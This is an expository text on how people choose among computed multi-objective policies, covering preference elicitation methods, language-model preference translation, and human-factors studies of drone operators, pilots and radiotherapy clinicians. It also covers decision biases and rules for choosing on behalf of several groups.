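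The weights may also have been wrong. In three of the four methods, participants say how important an objective is without being told how much of it is at stake. Someone who says risk matters more than distance hasn't said whether they would accept a detour of one block or ten. In the fourth method, participants see actual routes, but only extreme ones. They may also have changed their minds on seeing the plans, or liked something the model left out, such as a route with fewer turns. The arbitrary plan could have been a good one for someone with different priorities, so choosing it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

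The study can't separate these explanations. Showing people the same pair twice would have helped, because random choices would change more often than real preferences. Still, a system that turned stated preferences into a plan and launched it immediately would often use a plan that people liked less than an arbitrary one. It should at least show people the plan next to an alternative before launching it.

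Participants also compared a single plan with a multi-strategy, which appeared on the map as several possible routes. They judged the multi-strategy more informative in 71% of cases, but preferred it in only 51%, which is no different from chance. They were more satisfied with it in 56% of cases, but that result is only just significant, and the test exaggerates the evidence by treating each person's three answers as independent.

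### Comparing and ranking policies

The range of one to four blocks per fire zone is too wide to decide between routes B and C. The operator can decide by answering one question about which route they prefer, with no mention of weights. If they pick C and their trade-off rate is constant, avoiding a fire zone is worth at least two blocks to them.

When there are many policies, the software has to choose which ones to ask the operator about. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how much the operator would like each policy and how uncertain that estimate is. The software repeatedly asks about a policy that might improve on the best so far and updates its estimates from the answer. It shows only achievable policies, to avoid raising false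 hopes.

Researchers have compared several ways to ask an operator about preferences. In pairwise comparison, the operator compares the winner of each round with a new policy. If the first policy wins every round, the answers don't show how the other policies compare with each other. In ranking, the operator inserts each new policy into an ordered list, which gives the full order from the same number of policies. In clustering, the operator picks the best policy and groups the others by how good they are. In experiments with simulated and human users, ranking produced better estimates than pairwise comparison, and people liked it most.

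Starting the software with the assumption that all objectives count equally helped when it had few answers to learn from, but the researchers had to remove this assumption later because it kept the estimates from improving. When operators occasionally reversed an earlier answer, keeping both answers worked about as well as deleting them.

*Comparative Synthesis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to computer networks, where an engineer must divide capacity between competing kinds of traffic. Its system, Net10Q, keeps a pool of possible scoring rules, each paired with the network design that is best under it. For each question, the engineer judges either whether a new design is better than the best so far or which of two designs is better. Net10Q picks the question whose less helpful answer would rule out the most candidates.

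The newer drone's four routes, which take 10, 12, 15 and 20 minutes, show how this works. If the operator has a constant rate, the best route depends on how many minutes a drone is worth to them:

| Value of a drone | Best route |
|---|---|
| Under 50 minutes | 10 minutes, 8% risk |
| 50 to 150 minutes | 12 minutes, 4% risk |
| 150 to 500 minutes | 15 minutes, 2% risk |
| Over 500 minutes | 20 minutes, 1% risk |

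Asking the operator to choose between the 12-minute and 15-minute routes rules out half of the list, whatever they answer. A second question finds the best route, and six questions would be enough for 64 routes ordered similarly.

This fast elimination requires a suitable order. Wang and colleagues prove that one exists for two objectives under fairly common conditions. In the worst case, each question removes only one candidate. Even then, they prove that the median result after n questions is at least as good as a fraction 2^(−1/(n+1)) of the possible designs, or about 94% after ten questions. In simulations with perfectly consistent answers, Net10Q needed at most five questions to match what a simpler method achieved in ten.

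Seventeen people, most of them networking researchers or practitioners, then tried an earlier version of Net10Q. They answered up to ten questions each, typically taking 8 to 12 seconds per question. All 14 people who were asked said the final design was consistent or somewhat consistent with their policy. The other three took part before the researchers added this question.

That looks much better than Chen and Parker's 63%, but the test was easier because participants judged the recommendation without an arbitrary alternative next to it, and "somewhat consistent" could describe many designs. The method also depends on its pool of scoring rules. If the pool has no rule that resembles what the engineer wants, even perfectly consistent answers can lead to a poor design.

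### Setting and revising aspiration levels

An operator may find it easier to say what result would be good enough. They could ask the search drone for a 14-minute mission with a 4% risk of loss, even though no policy achieves both. The software then calculates how far each policy misses each target and picks the one with the smallest worst miss:

- P misses by 4 percentage points.
- Q misses by 1 minute and 1 percentage point.
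- R misses by 6 minutes.

If the software counts a minute and a percentage point equally, it picks Q. Counting them equally is also a choice of weights, so the result again depends on the units. If time is measured in seconds, Q misses by 60 and the software picks P.

The operator can then change the targets based on the results. In NIMBUS, the operator looks at one result and says which objectives should improve as much as possible, improve to a certain level, stay the same, worsen up to a limit, or change freely. The software then looks for a result that fits these choices.

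*Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* describes how an engineer, Kristian Sahlstedt, used this method to design a wastewater treatment plant. Each new result from the full simulator took about half an hour, so the researchers computed 195 designs in advance and estimated the results between them. Sahlstedt could then explore estimates in seconds and ask for actual designs at the end. The table leaves out the fifth objective, the amount of sludge.

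| Result | Nitrogen left in the water (g/m³) | Power (kW) | Chemicals (g/m³) | Biogas (m³/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate 1, a neutral compromise | 16.67 | 412.2 | 21.89 | 9,731 |
| Estimate 2 | 17.13 | 416.3 | 27.86 | 9,935 |
| Estimate 3 | 17.30 | 419.0 | 16.27 | 9,560 |
| Estimate 4 | 17.74 | 414.6 | 14.41 | 9,571 |
| Actual design based on estimate 1 | 16.80 | 414.1 | 18.24 | 9,626 |
| Actual design based on estimate 4, his choice | 17.10 | 411.6 | 15.10 | 9,529 |

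He saw from Estimate 2 that producing 2% more biogas would take 27% more chemicals, and he then moved towards designs that used fewer. Compared with the other actual design, his final choice leaves slightly more nitrogen in the water and produces less biogas, but uses less power and 17% fewer chemicals. He was involved for only about an hour.

He already knew both the plant and the software, so a newcomer might find the process harder. He might also have reached a different design from a different starting point. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) cites earlier work in which people's final choices could depend on where they started. They also often stopped after a few rounds, perhaps because they were tired rather than satisfied.

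### Picking a point directly

When operators pick directly from the menu, the software doesn't need a model of their preferences, so it can't get those preferences wrong. An operator can choose Q because of the daylight, or for a reason they can't put into words.

The disadvantage of direct choice is that it doesn't carry over to the next mission. If the wind changes and the software computes three new policies, yesterday's choice of R doesn't determine which one the operator would want today. A trade-off rate or a rule such as "the fastest route with at most a 2% risk" can be reused. Direct choice is therefore best for occasional decisions with a short menu. For frequent decisions, the operator could pick from a few menus, let the software infer a rule, and check which policies the rule selects from other menus.

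### Asking in ordinary language

Researchers have also used language models to let people describe what they want in their own words. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) found that the models it tested could not reliably solve optimisation problems by themselves, but could translate constraints and preferences into code for a dedicated solver. ParetoChat divides the work the same way. A language model turns a request into weights, targets or priorities, an ordinary optimiser finds a solution, and the model explains the result.

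Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with another language model playing the user, whose satisfaction depended on a hidden formula. With ParetoChat, this simulated user looked at 5 to 7 solutions on average, compared with about 9 to 25 for NIMBUS and a method based on targets. ParetoChat was often competitive when the formula was a weighted sum, but it had the worst average results on all four types of problem when the formula took other forms.

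The translation can go wrong, as in a real example from the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, which has to assign orders to couriers. A user asked ParetoChat to minimise delivery delay, and it put a weight of 0.8 on delay and 0.1 on each of the other two objectives, which gave a total delay of 288 minutes. When the user asked for the lowest delay possible, ParetoChat repeated the same weights. On the third request, it raised the weight on delay to 0.9 and found a solution with 285 minutes. But a weighted sum still trades delay against other objectives, and the user had asked for delay to come first. ParetoChat applied a strict order of priority only when the user named that method.

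ParetoChat displays its weights so that users can correct them. This user knew enough to do that, but someone who needs software to choose the weights may not notice that they are wrong. Users could more easily check a stated trade-off, such as how many minutes of courier travel the software would add to save a minute of delay.

Language models can make large errors when they have to produce the weights themselves. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) had four older language models turn people's comments into weights between 0 and 1 for a mobile robot. Compared with weights the researchers set by hand, the average error ranged from 0.10 for the best model to 0.44 for the worst. The worst model's error on the weight for keeping away from people was 0.81.

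Twenty-four people gave high ratings to the rules and explanations produced by two of the models, but they didn't see a robot follow the rules. In separate tests, a robot told to keep its distance from people did so. In a home kitchen, its average distance from a person rose from 1.42 to 2.01 metres, but its speed also fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. A person who approved the rule might not have expected the robot to slow down so much.

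Other systems use the language model to choose from an existing set of options. Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LISTEN to Your Preferences* with flights, headphones and 4,938 Pareto-optimal university exam schedules. In one version, the model reads a person's written priorities, proposes weights, examines the option that scores highest and revises the weights. In the other, it picks the best option from each of several random batches and then chooses among those picks.

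Weights worked poorly when people had firm limits. For headphones, only 5.5% of randomly chosen weight vectors selected one of the expert's 15 favourites. When the researchers removed requirements such as a strict budget from the description, that share rose to 24.4%. The version that used weights also improved significantly. The tournament did well with either description.

The researchers also gave the written priorities to four other people for each task. Some chose very well, but many chose an option that wasn't among the expert's favourites. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a written description can leave out much of what its author wants, so a better language model may not fix the problem.

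This matters most when the model takes over the person's role entirely. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), a language model picks the better of two traffic outcomes, skipping pairs when its confidence is low, and the system learns from its choices. After the initial setup, no person judges any comparisons, so nobody has the chance to look at two outcomes and realise the instructions left something out.

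## How people choose between risk and performance

Very few experiments have shown people a computed Pareto front and recorded which policy they picked. The closest evidence comes from studies of people supervising unmanned vehicles, rerouting airliners or planning radiotherapy, and from psychology experiments on how people weigh one objective against another. The airline and radiotherapy studies tested professionals. Most of the others tested students or online workers, who had little to lose from a bad choice.

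### Changing a planner's objectives during a mission

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) asked 30 people to supervise four simulated vehicles that searched an area, tracked targets and destroyed hostile ones. An automated planner proposed schedules, which the person could accept, change or reject. Ten people used a planner with fixed objectives, ten could tell it to prioritise one of five objectives at a time, and ten could select any combination. The objectives were covering ground, carrying out requested searches, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel.

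People could only switch each objective on or off. A selected objective had a weight of 1 and an unselected one a weight of 0.05. The exception was destroying targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected so that the planner would not plan attacks without permission. The researchers did not let people set numerical weights because people tend to adjust too little from the first number they see.

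Each person ran two 20-minute missions, one with constant instructions and one with new instructions every five minutes. The three groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched, the targets they found, the time they spent tracking them or the number they destroyed. With only ten people per group, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

The groups did differ in situational awareness, or how well people knew what was happening in the mission. The researchers measured it with questions during the mission and by checking whether people correctly relabelled unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. People who could combine objectives relabelled targets much more accurately than those with the fixed planner (p = 0.003). They also did better on the questions, but that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). They rated their own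 performance and confidence highest, even though their missions went no better. An operator's confidence after adjusting the objectives is therefore poor evidence that the adjustment helped.

When the instructions made finding new targets the top priority, the group limited to one objective found the most in the first five minutes. But three of its ten members destroyed a target while the rules forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. The group also changed its settings about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for the people who could combine objectives. Clare and colleagues think this extra work probably led to the violations, although inexperience or poor training could also explain them.

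The participants were students and researchers, and only one had served in the military, but an earlier experiment with the same system had found that military experience made no difference to performance. A bigger limitation is that participants were told which goals mattered. The experiment therefore tested whether people can pass priorities on to a planner, and it provides little evidence about how they would weigh risk against performance themselves. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, reports the same experiment, so an independent replication is still needed.

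Clare and colleagues also describe a smaller study by Forest and colleagues in which people did bring in their own values. Six participants planned drone missions in advance, with instructions to hit valuable targets and finish quickly. The best plans on those two measures came from an interface that did not let people change the weights. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had also considered other things, such as how much risk they would tolerate. They rated the interface with the most control over the weights highest. When they could change the weights, they may have scored worse because they chose plans they thought were better. If so, their good judgement would look like error to anyone who saw only the logged scores.

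Giving people more chances to choose can also hurt performance. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* found in a similar simulation that rapid replanning could overload operators and make the whole system perform worse. Operators may therefore do worse if they get a new menu of policies every time the wind changes than if they get new menus less often.

### Pilots and a suggested route

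Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested 30 airline pilots who had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. Each pilot had to reroute four simulated flights around bad weather, using one of three versions of a planning tool:

- **Sketching:** the pilot drew a route, and the computer calculated its fuel use and arrival time.
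- **On request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** the computer also suggested a route at the start, before the pilot had asked for one.

The software treated the weather forecast as certain. Like a verified policy, its routes were optimal only relative to its model, and they could be bad where the model was wrong. On one flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it suggested a route between two severe storms that might have merged.

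| Version | Pilots who took the suggested route in an easy case | Pilots who took the dangerous route to San Antonio |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| On request | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

In the easy case, the suggested route was reasonable, but most pilots who sketched their own went further around the storm in case the forecast was wrong. This difference between the versions was statistically significant. Drawing the route one leg at a time made the pilots zoom in on the point where it came close to the storm.

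The evidence from the San Antonio flight is weaker. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, but this was four pilots instead of one. A gap at least this large would occur about 30% of the time even if the two designs worked equally well. However, later evidence points the same way. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) reports on 27 airline dispatchers as well as 30 pilots, and concludes that an early suggestion from the computer can strongly influence people towards a poor decision.

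Lack of effort doesn't fully explain why pilots accepted the dangerous route. Nine of the ten with automatic suggestions worked out routes on both sides of the storms, compared with five of those who sketched and three of those who could ask for a route. Several rejected the western route because they found turbulence there, then went back to the computer's eastern route without examining it as critically. One later said he would have preferred the western route. So even if a log shows that an operator opened several policies, they may not have compared them properly.

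Working without suggestions also had drawbacks. On another flight, four of the ten pilots who sketched routes chose to pass south of a storm, which took about 8 minutes longer and used 3% more fuel than going north. Three pilots in this group had never looked at the winds. On the flight to San Antonio, one pilot went so far around the weather that he used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route required.

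The last flight offered a trade-off between risk and performance. The northern route past a storm near Dallas was faster, but the storm was drifting slowly toward it. The southern route took 3 minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route. Layton and colleagues could not tell whether the pilots disagreed about how much to value safety or about what the storm would do. The same is true for anyone reading a log that records only the chosen route. Asking each pilot how likely the storm was to reach the northern route would help to distinguish the two explanations.

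### Checking a recommended plan

Several recent experiments ask people to choose between two vehicles for a mission, with a computer recommending one of them. The vehicles differ in travel time, fuel use and how easily others can detect them. A display gives a percentage weight for each of these factors, so people can calculate which vehicle is better without judging how much each factor matters. Like Sukkerd and colleagues' study of a delivery robot, these experiments test whether people notice a bad recommendation.

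*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested 142 students, who chose the better vehicle 89% of the time with a computer's recommendations and 85% without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time, so students and computer together did better than either alone. But the recommendations also made students slightly less accurate at noticing errors in the supporting figures (93%, down from 94%).

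Some of the students also saw charts that explained the computer's calculations. The charts significantly improved decisions when they came with a recommendation, but not when they came without one. The difference between these two results was not significant (p = 0.28), so the data don't establish the paper's conclusion that the charts helped only when a recommendation came with them.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let students choose on each mission whether to see a fuller explanation. They asked for one 41% of the time, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. Labelling a mission as high risk made no difference, even though a mistake then cost them more of their bonus. If operators behave the same way, they will examine a puzzling choice closely but may approve an easy-looking one with little scrutiny, even when much more is at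 stake. Losing part of a bonus is much less serious than losing a drone or a hiker, though, so operators might respond more strongly to real danger.

Fuller explanations did not improve accuracy in this study alone, but they did when the researchers pooled it with their earlier studies. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) also found that explanations improved accuracy, but telling people how confident the computer was did not. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of earlier research, describes several studies in which explanations helped people accept good proposals and reject bad ones.

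These benefits may not carry over to situations that keep changing. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), people had to judge intentions as a scene developed. A computer aid improved their performance, but they still did worse than the aid would have done alone, and explanations made no significant difference. When the researchers took the aid away, people showed little sign of having learned the task. *Teammates Instead of Tools* studied teams with several drones and found signs that people were complacent about the software's mistakes when they had only a veto.

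Published logs from working systems are still very small. *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* (2026) recorded 16 recommendations to two research operators supervising a vessel. They accepted 14 and took an average of 4.8 seconds to respond. These results could reflect good advice or automatic approval. The acceptance rate would be more informative if the log also showed how often the advice was wrong and whether the operators rejected it in those cases.

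### Clinicians who pick from a front

Radiotherapy clinicians already choose from computed Pareto fronts. A treatment plan has to give the tumour enough radiation while sparing the organs around it, and reducing the dose to one organ often raises it elsewhere. Planners traditionally adjust the weights on these goals by trial and error until a doctor approves the result. With multicriteria optimisation, software first computes a set of Pareto-optimal plans. A clinician then moves a slider for each objective, and the software blends the computed plans and shows the new doses immediately.

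The clearest benefit is speed. In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment*, Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015) had three novices plan treatments for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. The novices took 43 minutes per plan on average, including about 20 minutes with the sliders, while experienced planners using the conventional method needed roughly 205 minutes. Two cancer specialists, who did not know which method had produced which plan, gave the conventional plans an average of 3.8 out of 5 for general quality and the novices' plans 3.6, a difference that was not significant. In side-by-side comparisons, they preferred the conventional plan 60% of the time.

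The novices' plans also show how the choice of objectives affects the outcome. The sliders covered the salivary glands but not the structures used in swallowing. The predicted risk of a dry mouth, based on the dose to the gland farther from the tumour, fell from 27% to 19%. The predicted risk of swallowing problems did not change significantly (35% to 37%). Kierkels and colleagues had expected no improvement in swallowing risk because none of the objectives addressed it.

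A designer can add the missing sliders, but people may not use all of them. *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)* (2025) included objectives for the throat muscles in plans for ten patients. The front had 15 objectives, but planners used only nine of the sliders, and planning took 27 minutes on average. The paper leaves open whether a more active role for doctors leads to better decisions for individual patients.

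In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017) had doctors choose treatment plans for 22 patients they had already treated, 12 with brain tumours and 10 with prostate cancer. The researchers compared these plans with the ones the patients had actually received. Dosimetrists, the specialists who normally prepare such plans, had made the original plans with similar software.

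The doctors made different trade-offs. For prostate patients, they protected the bladder and rectum better from high doses but covered less of the safety margin around the target. For brain tumours, they accepted a higher maximum dose to the brainstem. Two weeks later, they compared each pair of plans without knowing who had made which:

| Comparison | Preferred the doctor's plan | Preferred the dosimetrist's plan | No preference |
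|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Prostate, same doctor | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Prostate, another doctor | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Excluding the other doctor's judgements, doctors preferred their own earlier picks in 5 cases and the dosimetrists' plans in 12. A split at least this uneven would arise about 14% of the time by chance, so it doesn't prove that the doctors chose badly. But it shows that people who pick a point on a front may not prefer it later. The sliders may have drawn the doctors' attention to individual doses that mattered less when they looked at the whole plan. Or the dosimetrists may have had better plans to choose from, since they could adjust the objectives for each patient. The doctors rated every plan as acceptable.

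Doctors took about 7 minutes on prostate cases with either method, while the new method cut brain cases from 20–25 minutes to about 15. These comparisons slightly favor the new method because they use the doctors' times after some practice, and the first five prostate plans took 13 minutes each. The times for the usual procedure came partly from staff interviews and published averages.

Other clinicians may want something different from the same front. *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment Among Radiation Oncologists* (2021) found that the doctors and physicists of a single department differed widely in the improvements they suggested to plans. When one doctor and one physicist assessed plans a second time, their requests matched their earlier ones only 28% and 46% of the time, respectively. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* (2018) notes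 that choices from a front vary noticeably with a doctor's experience.

This variation makes it hard to tell whether a good plan is due to the method. *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* (2024) reports lower doses to healthy tissue in stomach cancer. But one person designed all the conventional plans and another designed all the multicriteria ones, so the improvement could have come from either the software or the planner. None of these comparisons followed patients to see whether the chosen plans led to better health.

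Some hospitals may soon let software choose the plan. *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* (2026) describes software that computes the front and selects a plan from it, which dosimetrists then review. Its developers tested it on 10 earlier prostate cases and then in a 10-month pilot. They say hospitals have struggled to use fronts partly because of long computing times and a lack of training, and because a plan can get worse when software converts it into instructions for the machine. The treatment a patient receives may therefore differ from the point the clinician picked.

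### The first policy on the screen

The clinicians may have been inconsistent because they were unsure what was best for a patient. Psychologists have also found that the way a choice is presented can change what people choose, although almost all of their evidence comes from students, online workers and other volunteers.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to whatever one sees first. Buchanan and Corner (1997) found in *The Effects of Anchoring in Interactive MCDM Solution Methods* that the starting solution could influence which solution people finally chose. The pilots who saw an automatic suggestion may have shown something similar, but the suggestion was also advice, so their behaviour isn't a pure case of anchoring.

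Analysts can detect anchoring from a log if the software varies the first policy at random. Suppose the search drone's screen opens on P, the fast and risky policy, in 100 missions and on R, the slow and safe one, in another 100. If operators pick R 45 times in the first set and 65 times in the second, the opening screen probably changed about one choice in five. If the screen always opens on R, nobody can tell whether operators prefer R or just keep the policy they see first.

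When the menu is short, showing all the policies at once removes the obvious starting point. For longer searches, Miettinen, Eskelinen and colleagues (2010) designed NAUTILUS, a method that starts from a result worse than anything on the front and improves every objective at each step. The person never has to give up something they already have, so they have less reason to stay with the first result. A designer could also ask operators to state a rough preference before revealing a recommendation. Operators would still get the computer's help, but they would have a chance to notice if they disagreed with it.

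### Extra policies on the chart

In the attraction effect, adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one option, but not clearly worse than another, makes the first option more popular, even if nobody picks the decoy. Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2017) tested this with online workers in *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization*. They partially replicated the effect with tables and found a similar one with scatter plots, which persisted when a plot contained many options.

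No policy on a Pareto front is dominated, but one can look dominated, and so act as a decoy, on a chart that leaves out an objective. The drone policy S, for example, is on the front only because it flies over no houses. On a plot without overflight, S looks worse than P, so it could make P look better than it did next to R alone.

A log would then show people choosing P over R more often in missions where S was on the screen. Dimara, Bailly and colleagues (2019) tried two remedies in *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations*. Highlighting the best options weakened the effect, and letting people remove dominated points from view reduced it strongly. For the drone, however, removing S would also hide the only route that spares the residents. Marking the number of residents next to each point would be better.

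*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found the attraction effect when numbers described the options, but generally not when people saw pictures or experienced the options directly. Menus usually describe policies with numbers, so designers should still watch for the effect.

Even a complete chart can lead operators to favor the middle of the front. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found that an option became more attractive when it was a compromise between two extremes. Suppose 40 of 100 operators choose Q when the menu contains only P and Q. If their preferences are stable, Q should not gain support when R is added and Q becomes the middle option. If 50 of 100 then choose Q, its middle position has probably helped it. A designer can test for this by occasionally leaving out an end of the front that operators almost never choose.

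### Weights that ignore the range

When people say how important an objective is, they often pay too little attention to the range between its best and worst values. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied this range and found that people did not adjust their weights enough. Chen and Parker's participants may have made the same mistake.

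Suppose the drone's software divides each objective by its range, and an operator always gives time and risk equal weights. On a windy day, the available policies take 10 to 20 minutes and carry a 1% to 8% risk of losing the drone. Equal weights then make 10 minutes worth 7 percentage points of risk, so saving a drone is worth about 143 minutes. On a calm day, the times are the same but the risks range only from 1% to 2%. Equal weights then make 10 minutes worth 1 percentage point, so saving a drone is worth 1,000 minutes.

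To keep the value of a drone at 143 minutes, the operator would have to lower the weight on risk from 50% to about 13%. In a log, the bias would appear as weights that barely change from day to day while the implied trade-off rate changes widely.

Swing weighting reduces the problem by including the ranges in the question. The operator says whether they would rather cut the mission from 20 minutes to 10 or cut the risk from 2% to 1%, instead of saying whether risk matters more than time.

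### Choosing and matching

People can also contradict themselves when they see all the figures. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) described two road safety programmes. One would cut deaths to 500 a year for $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When people had to choose, about two thirds picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one cost missing and had to fill in a figure that would make the programmes equally good. Only about 4% of their answers implied a preference for the safer programme.

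When people choose between options, they seem to give more weight to the objective they consider more important, here saving lives. Filling in a number, which psychologists call matching, makes them think about how much of one objective they would trade for the other.

The drone operator could show the same pattern. Asked how long R could take and still be as good as P, they might say 14 minutes. Accepting 4 extra minutes to lower the risk by 7 percentage points implies that they value a drone at about 57 minutes. But if they then pick R over P when R takes 20 minutes, that choice implies a value of at least 143 minutes. Software that learns from the operator's picks would therefore fly more cautiously than software that asks for a trade-off rate.

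Neither answer is clearly the true one. The conflict remains even if the operator is asked only one kind of question, but the designer can see it in the log only if the log contains both kinds. The designer can then show the operator the two rates and ask which they would defend to somebody else, or whether something other than time and risk explains the difference.

### Small probabilities

Risks on a menu of verified policies are often small, and people tend to give small stated probabilities too much weight. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the size of this effect from the choices of 25 graduate students between gambles for money. For losses, a probability p had about the influence of:

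w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

The effect on the drone's menu could be large. Suppose an operator thinks a drone is worth 100 minutes. The last two columns add 100 minutes, multiplied by the actual or the felt risk, to the mission time:

| Policy | Actual risk | Felt risk | Total cost with the actual risk | Total cost with the felt risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8% | 14.9% | 18.0 minutes | 24.9 minutes |
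| Q | 5% | 11.1% | 20.0 minutes | 26.1 minutes |
| R | 1% | 4.0% | 21.0 minutes | 24.0 minutes |

P is the best policy by the operator's own values, but R feels best. The formula is based on students' gambling choices, so the exact figures may not apply to drone operators. Operators may even make the opposite error, as people who learn about a risk from experience often do. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) found that people who sampled outcomes themselves gave rare events too little weight. Someone who flies R 50 times has about a 60% chance of never losing a drone, and may start to treat the risk as zero.

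A new operator who reads the menu may therefore be too cautious, and an experienced one too bold. In a log, operators would drift from R towards P after a long run of safe flights and jump back to R after a crash, even though the model and its probabilities had not changed. Some of this switching would be sensible if the operators had good reason to doubt the model. To tell the difference, the designer could ask them what they think the risk is.

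Operators should find risks easier to compare as counts out of the same number, such as 80, 50 or 10 drones lost in a thousand flights, than as one in 12.5, one in 20 or one in 100. The display could also show how many losses the model predicts for the flights an operator has already made. After 50 flights with R, the expected number is only 0.5, so an operator who has had no losses can see that this is weak evidence that the policy is safer than the menu indicates.

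## Choosing on behalf of several people

An operator who picks the fast drone route P accepts an 8% risk of losing the drone, but the people living under the route bear part of that risk. Trading time against risk then means weighing the hiker's interests against the residents'. The operator can no longer decide which policy is right just by considering how much they would personally give up to save a drone.

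### Objectives and people

A Pareto front can be drawn over objectives, measured in units such as minutes and percentage points, or over welfare, meaning how good each policy is for each person. Economists usually describe a person's welfare with a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the person likes more.

The two fronts can contain different policies. P, Q and R are all Pareto-optimal on time and risk. Suppose everyone affected would give up 200 minutes to save a drone. They would all rank R first, so only R would be on the welfare front. If one person would instead give up only 60 minutes, that person would rank P first, and all three policies would be on the welfare front. An operator who sees only the objectives can't tell these cases apart, and might pick P even when everyone affected prefers R.

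### Three rules and three winners

Suppose hikers and two villages, East and West, plan to share a drone that searches for lost people and watches for wildfires. Software has computed three verified plans. Fast flies straight over West, Careful avoids houses but reaches hikers slowly, and Middle is a compromise. A representative of each group scores the plans on a scale where having no drone, the outcome if talks fail, scores 0.

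| Plan | Hikers | East | West | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90 | 60 | 10 | 160 | 54,000 |
| Middle | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 125,000 |
| Careful | 20 | 62 | 55 | 137 | 68,200 |

All three plans are Pareto-optimal for the groups, so someone needs a rule for choosing between them.

The economist John Harsanyi recommended adding up people's utilities with fixed weights. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) summarises his theorem: if people agree on the probabilities, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises such a sum. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. With equal weights, Fast has the highest sum. Middle has the highest sum with weights of 30% for hikers, 20% for East and 50% for West, and Careful does with 10% for hikers and 45% each for East and West.

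These weights compare different people, unlike the weights that one person puts on objectives. If West's representative had used a scale twice as long, West's scores would be 20, 100 and 110, and the equal-weight sum would select Middle. Someone has to decide whether a point means the same to West as to the hikers, because no one can determine that from the scores alone.

John Nash's bargaining solution avoids this comparison. It subtracts each party's fallback, the utility they would get if talks failed, and selects the plan with the highest product of gains:

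(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × (u₃ − d₃)

Here u is a party's utility from the plan and d is its fallback. All the fallbacks are 0, so Middle wins. Doubling West's scores doubles every product and leaves the winner unchanged. (If the groups also accept lotteries, as Nash's theory allows, the best product comes from choosing Middle with a probability of about 85% and Fast otherwise.)

But the result depends heavily on the fallback. Suppose a neighbouring valley offers to lend the hikers a drone, which gives them a fallback of 45. Careful is now worse for them than taking that offer. The product is 27,000 for Fast and 12,500 for Middle, so Fast wins. The hikers get a better plan because they have a better alternative, even though they don't need the drone any more than before.

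In a majority vote, Careful beats each of the other plans by two votes to one. The vote uses only rankings, so it doesn't measure how much each group cares. Moving from Middle to Careful lowers the hikers' score by 30 points and raises the villages' scores by 12 and 5.

| Rule | Winner | Comparing people | If talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | Fast | A point is worth the same to everyone | The rule ignores this, so a group may do worse than without a deal |
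| Nash bargaining | Middle | No comparison, but scores must reflect how each group values gambles | A better fallback earns a better deal |
| Majority vote | Careful | No comparison, and each representative counts equally | The rule assumes that the losers stay |

I don't expect any group to be neutral about the rule, since the table makes it obvious which policy wins under each rule. The groups should therefore agree on a rule before they see the scores.

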